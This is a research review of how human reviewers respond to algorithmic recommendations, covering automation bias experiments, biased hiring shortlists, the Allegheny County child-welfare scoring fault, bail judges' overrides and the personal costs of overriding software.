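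Beck and colleagues tried to change workers' beliefs through experience. For half of the workers, the AI's first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no difference to how the workers handled the next seven suggestions. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion people already hold.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and had higher overall accuracy, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that explain the result.

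Scepticism also had an unusual advantage in this task because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. A hypothetical sceptic might catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 40% of correct outputs, while an enthusiast catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct outputs. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 65.7% of the time and the enthusiast 64.3%. If one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic is right 60.5% of the time and the enthusiast 69.5%. An employer who chose sceptical reviewers because of this study could therefore get worse decisions if its software is rarely wrong.

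Half of the workers only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while the others also had to type the right one. The second group rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the group that only clicked, but accuracy did not differ in the fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people object less readily, which is a change in response bias, without affecting how well they could tell correct figures from incorrect ones.

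This is also the only result to hint that workers sometimes notice an error but leave it unchanged. They had to type a number only after deciding that something was wrong, so some probably had doubts but clicked "correct" to avoid the typing. If the same happens in the workplace, an employer who requires a written justification for every override should expect fewer overrides, both good and bad.

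Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and most people could not expect to win it, so this is weak evidence that money never helps. But Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already trying hard, and the pattern of errors supports this, because a bonus does not help people apply an accounting rule they do not understand.

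### Whether experts do better

Much of the research on automation bias uses online workers or students, but the people who review recommendations in practice are usually trained. If experts resist wrong advice better than lay participants do, these studies underestimate how often real reviewers catch errors.

Studies disagree on whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 user studies of AI help with data analysis and decision-making. Many of the studies it discusses found automation bias, while others found little or none. Results conflicted even among studies in which the software proposed one option and a specialist could accept or reject it. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the results conflict because researchers test very different tasks and describe them poorly.

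Familiarity with the task may explain the difference. Unlike an online worker reading an emissions table for the first time, a doctor who can choose a treatment from the patient's raw data has an independent opinion to compare with the software's recommendation.

Some experts instead give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. In a hospital with accurate software, these radiologists' main error would be treating correct predictions as wrong, and warnings about automation bias would make this worse.

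Other professionals seem to perform much like lay people. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues studied doctors who saw an AI's classification of patients by sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. The doctors did not notice this from the results they saw, DHInsights reports, and their answers closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study by the same team. The passport staff in the face recognition test described earlier also did no better than untrained people.

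The evidence on experience within a profession is also inconclusive. Pathologists with longer careers relied less on the software. The estimated difference in reliance between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only two of the 28 participants were in the less experienced group. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. The trial had 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

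The studies of laypeople are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a professional will catch. The 31% for rule-based errors is mostly a result of people not knowing the rules, and an emissions accountant would surely do better. Beck and colleagues themselves warn against generalising this way, and ask whether loan officers would also let more errors stand if rejecting the software's advice meant extra paperwork.

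Studies of lay people are more useful for explaining why reviewers accept wrong output, because suggestions also sway pathologists and teachers. Skill at the exact judgement under review seems to protect reviewers, but a job title does not guarantee that skill.

Both the lay and expert studies also probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors, because they contained so many. Every mark the teachers reviewed was wrong, and so were most of the figures the online workers saw. Errors are usually much rarer in practice, which makes them easier to miss, as with fraudulent passport applications.

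## Whether reviewers correct flawed shortlists of applicants

The teachers and online workers in the previous section faced errors in particular cases, which a careful person could find by checking each case. Other flaws show up only across many lists, but a reviewer normally works on one list at a time. For example, the software may rank one group slightly too low, or an applicant's score may depend on an arbitrary choice by the software's developers.

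### A bias that shows only in totals

Suppose software picks a shortlist of five applicants for each vacancy and a recruiter reviews the shortlist. Half of all applicants are women, and they are as suitable as the men, so a fair system would give women half of the places over time. This system scores women slightly too low, so they get 45%.

If each place is an independent draw, a fair system will produce a list with one woman or none 19% of the time, and the biased system will do so 26% of the time. A recruiter who thought the system was as likely to be biased as fair should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is biased from 50% to only 58% after seeing such a list. Many lists will wrongly suggest that the biased system doesn't disadvantage women, since 41% of its lists contain more women than men.

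| Lists | Places | Women expected, fair system | Women expected, biased system | Typical chance variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 500 | 250 | 225 | 11 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 22 |

The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of lists, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. After 20 lists, the recruiter has seen about five fewer women than expected, which could easily happen by chance. After 400 lists, the shortfall is about 100 women, and a fair system would fall that far short less than once in 200,000 times. Someone has to add up the lists, probably from several recruiters, to detect the pattern.

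Even then, the usual checks could miss it. Women's selection rate is 0.82 of men's, which passes the US regulators' 0.8 test. Measures of overall ranking quality may not help either. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that a ranker can score well on a standard measure, based on the discounted sum described earlier, while systematically demoting one group.

Reviewers can reduce a bias that they haven't noticed. A recruiter who ignores the software's scores and judges every applicant on the shortlist accurately will reject some men whom the software overrated and keep some women whom it underrated, though this doesn't help women the software left off the shortlist. Researchers can therefore run a useful experiment by measuring how closely reviewers' choices follow the software's, without asking whether the reviewers noticed the bias.

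### Biased advice about equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led from the University of Washington, on the choices of 528 people in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All were men, and the researchers had picked work histories that other people rated as about equally good.

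The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which the participant chose him. They also removed trials with a mistake in the recommendations, which left 1,526. In each of these, the participant had chosen three of the four qualified candidates, so one racial group had two places and the other had one.

Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three language models preferred White candidates when screening CVs, then used those rates to favour either White candidates or the other group.

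| AI advice | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

People's choices followed the advice in both directions. When the advice was moderately biased, people favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did (75% and 74% for high-status jobs). Some of the comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant, but all of those for severe bias were.

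The 90% figure is the share of trials in which White candidates got two of the three places. Their share of all places was about 63%. Across the trials, 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others reached the interview, which is still a very large gap between equally qualified groups.

However, following the advice was not an error on any single list. The qualified candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable to break a tie with the recommendation, much as it was for the analysts in Anthropic's trial who had to choose between two sound methods. The harm arises only when many people break ties the same way. The experiment shows that people follow biased recommendations when the files give them no reason to disagree. Because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the experiment did not test what people do when software recommends a weaker White candidate over a stronger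 Black one.

People may resist a bias more if they recognise it. In an exploratory subgroup analysis, participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. This suggests that reviewers who dismiss the software's advice can still follow it when the bias is unfamiliar.

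Some participants, chosen at random, took an implicit association test before the hiring task. The test measures how strongly people link race with status by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Employers already use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first tended to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype about race and status about 13% more often. The effect of task order varied significantly with the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant.

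It is also unclear whether the test helped people resist the AI. Wilson and colleagues do not report that the test significantly changed the influence of the advice. The test may have pushed people's choices away from stereotypes, whatever the AI recommended. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions either.

### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

Professionals followed biased advice much less closely in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but the advice still biased their decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had about 500 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict from personal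 details who would do well at each task.

A "generic" version of each model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out, which lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. The researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers randomly assigned each professional no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its grade for every characteristic, so the generic AI could show two minus signs beside the word "female". The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

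Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as much as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This small influence was enough to reverse the gender bias. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. One person's 12 choices would reveal almost none of this, but the researchers could detect it because the group using the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total.

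Human oversight therefore did not prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, goes further in its summary, writing that oversight "may even perpetuate it". That depends on the comparison. Women did worse when people used the generic AI than when people decided alone. But the professionals departed from the AI's advice so often that their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's own would have been. This was not tested directly, because the AI did not decide alone for any group of applicants.

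Those departures were not skilled corrections, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. On average, participants with AI earned no more than those without it. Participants' preferences for one sex or nationality also influenced their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it agreed with their preferences. But preferences mattered equally with the generic AI, the fair AI and no AI, so the results seem to fit a simpler account in which the advice and the preferences had separate effects.

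In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the project, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. This would provide totals across many decisions, which nobody can see from a single pair.

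### Changing the order before the review

An employer could instead correct the ranking before anyone reviews it, but this helps only if reviewers' choices follow the new order. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested this with 1,079 online workers who played employers. The researchers used lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers looked for lists that placed most of the women in the bottom half.

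Participants chose four people from each list, in order of preference. They saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a fairness-adjusted order that put women second, fourth and sixth.

| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Adjusted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving help, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
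| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The adjusted order greatly increased the share of women among first choices but had a much smaller effect across all four choices. The change would therefore be large for an employer hiring one person but might be barely noticeable to one inviting four people to interview. A random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of that gain came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

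The workers' profiles, as well as their order, strongly influenced participants' choices. On a list where the women had better records than most of the men, they got 41% to 49% of the places even in TaskRabbit's order, and the adjustment added little. On a list where the men had completed far more tasks, women still got 18% to 26% of the places after the adjustment. All ten workers fitted on one page, so reordering could have a larger effect on a real website where employers stop partway down.

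Kaya and Bogers have since studied recruiters at work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could use or skip this list and search the database before contacting suitable people, usually 15 to 25. The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1.0 means parity.

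| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the software's list | 0.79 |
| People they then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Unlike the Joint Research Centre's experiment, this study directly compared the recruiters' choices with those of the software alone, and the recruiters' choices were closer to parity. They made some of this improvement when choosing from the software's list, and more by searching beyond it. A recruiter who could only accept or reject recommendations could not have made the second improvement.

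Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they could not have counted the women on a list. The researchers later inferred the missing genders from first names. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. That is possible if CVs contain other clues to gender, but the recruiters may just have valued experience that the software underrated.

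Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the higher ratio when they used it may reflect the kinds of vacancy involved. The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was available, qualified or not, so a ratio below 1.0 does not prove discrimination, nor does a higher ratio prove that recruiters chose better candidates. Overall totals can also hide differences between job categories. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in 13 of the 87 categories.

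### Scores that depend on which model produced them

An applicant's score can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. Two models may be equally accurate overall and still score the same applicant differently, perhaps because their developers trained them on different years of data. A reviewer who sees only one model's score of 4 cannot tell that the other model would have given the same applicant a 7.

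Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether real admissions decisions at a selective US university depended on which of two models scored the applicants. One was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. They were about equally accurate, but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to show, and the officers did not know which one they were seeing.

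Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary variation in scores from affecting admissions. But the data are compatible with an increase of up to about one point, and the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chance by as much as a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

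The paper also breaks the results down by how far apart the two scores were, and it appears to have reversed the signs in the rows where the first model gave the higher score. With the signs corrected, showing the higher score went with an admission rate 2.4 percentage points higher when the scores were three apart, but 4.3 percentage points lower when they were five apart. An effect that changes direction could well be chance, although the result for a gap of three gives more reason for doubt than the paper suggests.

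Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been small because officers paid little attention to the score, or because they used it but ignored modest differences in it. If officers mostly ignored the score, they would have been protected from arbitrary scores but gained little from informative ones.

The setting probably helped admissions officers resist the score. The university presented it as a rough guide to which applications to read early, not as a recommendation, and never used it as a cutoff. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. Participants in the University of Washington experiment had four minutes to choose among equally good candidates, with little besides the advice to guide them. That difference might explain the contrasting results even if admissions officers are no better than anyone else at resisting advice, but neither experiment varied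 how much other information people had.

Officers who compensate for arbitrary differences between two models will not necessarily correct a bias that both models share. The admissions experiment could not show whether they do, because it could detect an effect only where the models disagreed. Both models had learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions undervalued a group, both might score its members too low, and officers would see a low score whichever model the researchers chose.

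## When officials and managers override scores, and whether they are right

A reviewer who notices an error still has to change the outcome, which may mean contradicting the software on the record. Officials and managers override scores quite often in some systems and hardly ever in others. It is harder to establish whether their changes improve the decisions.

### Good and bad overrides

An official who catches more errors can still make decisions worse overall by overriding more correct recommendations. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first overrides 150, correcting 30 errors but introducing 120 new ones, so 140 final decisions are wrong. The second overrides ten, correcting eight errors and introducing two, so 44 are wrong.

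Rare overrides are harmless here because the software is seldom wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an official who changed only ten would leave at least 390 errors in place. This is one reason an override rate does not show what share of errors officials catch.

In real decisions, people may never learn whether an override was right. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody can see whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime while free. Similarly, an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. But a judge who releases someone against the software's advice may find out if police arrest that person again. Comparing only the known outcomes can mislead, because judges release the people they consider safe, and those people probably behave better than the jailed ones would have.

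### A fault in child-welfare scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to "screen in" each report, meaning send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that uses public records to estimate, for each child, the risk that someone will report the family again and the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it adds a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

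The county later found that some live database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family with a history of welfare involvement could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports in which the worker saw a score and was free to decide either way. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

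Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. The extra investigations therefore seem to have been justified.

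For reports that should have carried a mandatory flag, workers' screen-in rate stayed roughly constant even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as others with the same displayed score, except in the highest range, where they screened in fewer. They screened in 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers corrected the software even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

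That conclusion looks too strong. Two years later, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), reanalysed the county's data and counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the true rate behind the 57% could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. They also compared these reports with others that had the same correct score but no flag, which is a more useful comparison. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds that workers would screen in a report by about 2.4, although this did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.02). Investigations that followed a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to lead to a case. The flag may therefore have caused some needless investigations.

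The fault did not affect families at random, which complicates the encouraging result for low scores. Among reports with the same correct score, those displayed with too low a score had 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, and 2.8 times the odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case. These families seem to have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. Workers may have responded to that risk without noticing any conflict with the score.

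This hardly matters for the children, because the workers used information that the displayed score had missed. The workers still took the tool into account, since they screened in more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones after it was introduced. But the 60% figure is not the share of errors they detected, because some of those reports would have been investigated whatever the score, and nobody knows how many of the families that workers screened out needed help.

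### What the call workers knew

The workers had information from the call that the software lacked. They could also look up the family in the county's records system, which still held the correct information when the tool's queries returned zero. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three factors probably helped, but they could not test each one separately, and they wonder whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

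The tool showed only a score, with no explanation or list of inputs. A list might have helped a worker spot a false zero, but it might also have looked like a complete summary and discouraged the worker from opening the original records, which had the correct figure.

The workers corrected many individual outcomes but apparently did not discover the fault itself. A worker who disagrees with a score has no particular reason to suspect a broken database query, because even a working model sometimes misjudges a family. Finding the fault required comparing the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

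Other research also suggests that outside information is useful. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University in which advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target an estimated two-thirds of their interventions. But access to information does not guarantee good corrections. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Although the judges presumably had the case file each time, they tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

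The harm done by a wrong score may also depend on where the score falls. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. If a fault changes a score from 9 to 12, they may never need to correct it, because they would disregard either score.

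### When the reviewer knows no more than the software

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who had no such advantage. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. They also received a recommendation from either a statistical model or an earlier participant, and the researchers ensured that both sources were equally accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to submit the recommendation unchanged and let the other 184 change it first.

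Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, which made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who could not intervene. They were also less likely to change recommendations with large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as those at least 26 percentile points from the student's true rank.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
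|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that participants changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average change, when they made one | 11.3 points | 9.6 points |

Sele and Chugunova conclude that reviewers fail to serve as an "emergency brake", but their result supports this only for reviewers who see the same information as the software. If a student with a strong profile did badly because of illness on the day, the model would make a large error that none of the nine facts would reveal. Participants also got no feedback that might have taught them where the model went wrong. It is not surprising that they failed to tell large errors from small ones, since they had no good way to do so.

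The experiment is better evidence that reviewers with no useful knowledge to add can do harm when they change the software's output. The harm was small on average, at 0.6 points, and might be larger or smaller with experts. Sele and Chugunova point out that experts might correct the software more skilfully but might also rely on it less when it is right.

Reviewers' changes can also favour one group over another. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online workers predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), people in that experiment who had help from a risk assessment tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. The 2020 paper calls the wider evidence mixed, because another online experiment found that race did not influence people's predictions. Lee and colleagues cite further evidence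 from Green and Chen that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, even when the scores make people's predictions more accurate.

In Allegheny County, human decisions narrowed the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues report that workers using the tool screened in 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports. If the tool had chosen the same number of reports by displayed score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. This shows that human review does not always widen the gap, though it does not prove that the individual decisions were better.

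### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail judges have some information that the software lacks, but most of them seem to use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else.

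The judges overrode 18% of recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. (Defendants who stayed in jail because they did not pay bail count as detained.)

Some overrides reflect a judge's general leniency or strictness rather than disagreement about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 15 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. The researchers would estimate how many would have done so if the judge had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge chose worse than the algorithm if that number is 13, and better if it is 17.

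The judge jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if freed. Depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which in effect assigns judges at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore see similar defendants. Some release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their results nearly show how that whole group would behave if released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the outcome of releasing everyone in the group, and repeated this for many risk scores.

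On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. These shares are estimates for the whole group, and the data are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges did better.

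The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only override rates would therefore see no difference between the two groups. The better judges also had about as many years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm does not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address or an official's note that the defendant may threaten a witness. These facts appear in a written report, and judges in this city usually decide from that report before the hearing. The hearing lasts less than five minutes, and judges rarely ask the defendant anything. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to warnings like the one about threatening a witness.

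They also overreacted to memorable cases. After hearing a case in which another defendant allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important, while the better judges rated mental health, substance abuse and financial resources more highly.

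A judge in this study could look unskilled because they were pursuing an aim other than preventing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime. Judges can have other aims in sentencing. Lee and colleagues describe research from Virginia in which judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge who thinks young people deserve a second chance can accept the prediction and still give a lighter sentence, so a later offence would not prove the judge mistaken.

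The bail results are much worse than those from Allegheny County, but the reviewers faced different kinds of error. In Allegheny County, a call worker could check a false zero in a family's history against the record. A defendant's risk score may be calculated correctly and still turn out wrong, because nobody can look up what the defendant will do next month. To predict this better than the algorithm, a judge needs to know something relevant and weigh it correctly, and most of these judges apparently did not.

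### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern among hiring managers at 15 firms that employ low-skilled service workers. The firms had introduced an online test of personality, cognitive ability and technical skills. It rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the rating and could hire whomever they liked.

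The test contained useful information. After a firm introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer in jobs that the typical worker leaves after 99 days. The researchers then used data on about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers to examine whether managers improved on the test when they overrode it.

An exception occurs whenever a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose five green (higher-rated) and five yellow (lower-rated) applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, so there are two exceptions. The most possible is 20, if the manager had hired four yellows over all five greens, so the exception rate is 10%. The average rate across all the applicant pools was 22%.

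Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues allowed for the ratings of the available applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those hires should have stayed longer. The managers did not appear to be trading length of service for better work either, since the researchers found no evidence that exceptions went with higher productivity at the firms that measured output per hour.

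The hiring evidence is less direct than the bail study's. The data include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Less attractive workplaces could also have more refusals and faster turnover, so apparent overrides would go with shorter stays even if the managers' judgement was sound. Hoffman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing managers at the same location. Their results still cannot show which individual exceptions were mistakes, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed.

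### How often public officials disagree with the software

Override rates vary widely between public systems. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which predicts whether inmates will reoffend. The tool gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or modifies it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites research showing that staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time.

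| Software's output | What counts as disagreeing | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi risk assessment | Prison staff disagree with it | 3.2% |
| Bail: recommendation to release | Judge detains the defendant | 12% |
| Bail: recommendation to detain | Judge releases the defendant | 54% |
| Allegheny County: mandatory flag | Worker drops the report with a supervisor's approval | 34% |

The RisCanvi agreement rate does not prove that staff are rubber-stamping the tool's output, because it includes low-risk assessments, which may be easy to accept. The tool's positive predictive value is only 18%, meaning that fewer than one in five of the people it marks as likely to reoffend actually do. But staff cannot tell in advance which people those are, so overriding more of these labels would not necessarily improve decisions. The label may also be useful even though it is usually wrong about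 the individual, because the reoffending rate among everyone else may be well below 18%.

The two bail figures come from the same judges and the same algorithm. The judges were more than four times as likely to reject advice to detain as advice to release, and a single override rate would not show that difference.

### What it costs to disagree

Whether a reviewer overrides an output depends partly on the personal consequences. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong. Let A be the blame for accepting a wrong output, W the blame for overriding a correct one, and c the extra effort of an override. A reviewer who cares only about these costs will override when:

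p > (W + c) ÷ (A + W)

If a reviewer would receive 10 units of blame for either accepting a wrong output or overriding a correct one, and overriding takes no extra effort, the reviewer overrides when the output is more likely wrong than right. If overriding also requires a written explanation, and the reviewer minds that effort as much as 4 units of blame, the reviewer has to be 70% sure that the output is wrong. If the explanation is still required but the blame for accepting a wrong output falls to 5 units, because the reviewer can say that the software recommended it, the reviewer has to be 93% sure. Real reviewers also care about the person affected, but blame and effort still influence them.

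**Written reasons and approval.** An employer may require recruiters to explain themselves only when they disagree with a score, perhaps to discourage careless overrides. As the earlier experiment on emissions figures suggested, the extra work may discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. The requirement helps if most overrides are bad, as they seem to be among the bail judges, and hurts where reviewers know something important, as in Allegheny County.

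Allegheny County's approval rule also makes high scores harder to override than low ones. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report, but can investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone. After the county introduced the tool, the share of the highest-risk reports that workers screened in rose from 58% to 71% in the original analysis, and from 65% to 77% in the reanalysis. The approval rule cannot explain the whole increase, because workers also screened in reports at high rates when the fault had hidden the flag. Those reports usually still displayed high scores, so workers could respond to the risk without the rule.

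In the bail study, the officials who prepare the written reports can recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judges can override the algorithm for any reason and do so in 18% of cases. The two groups have different jobs, so the approval rule may not explain the difference.

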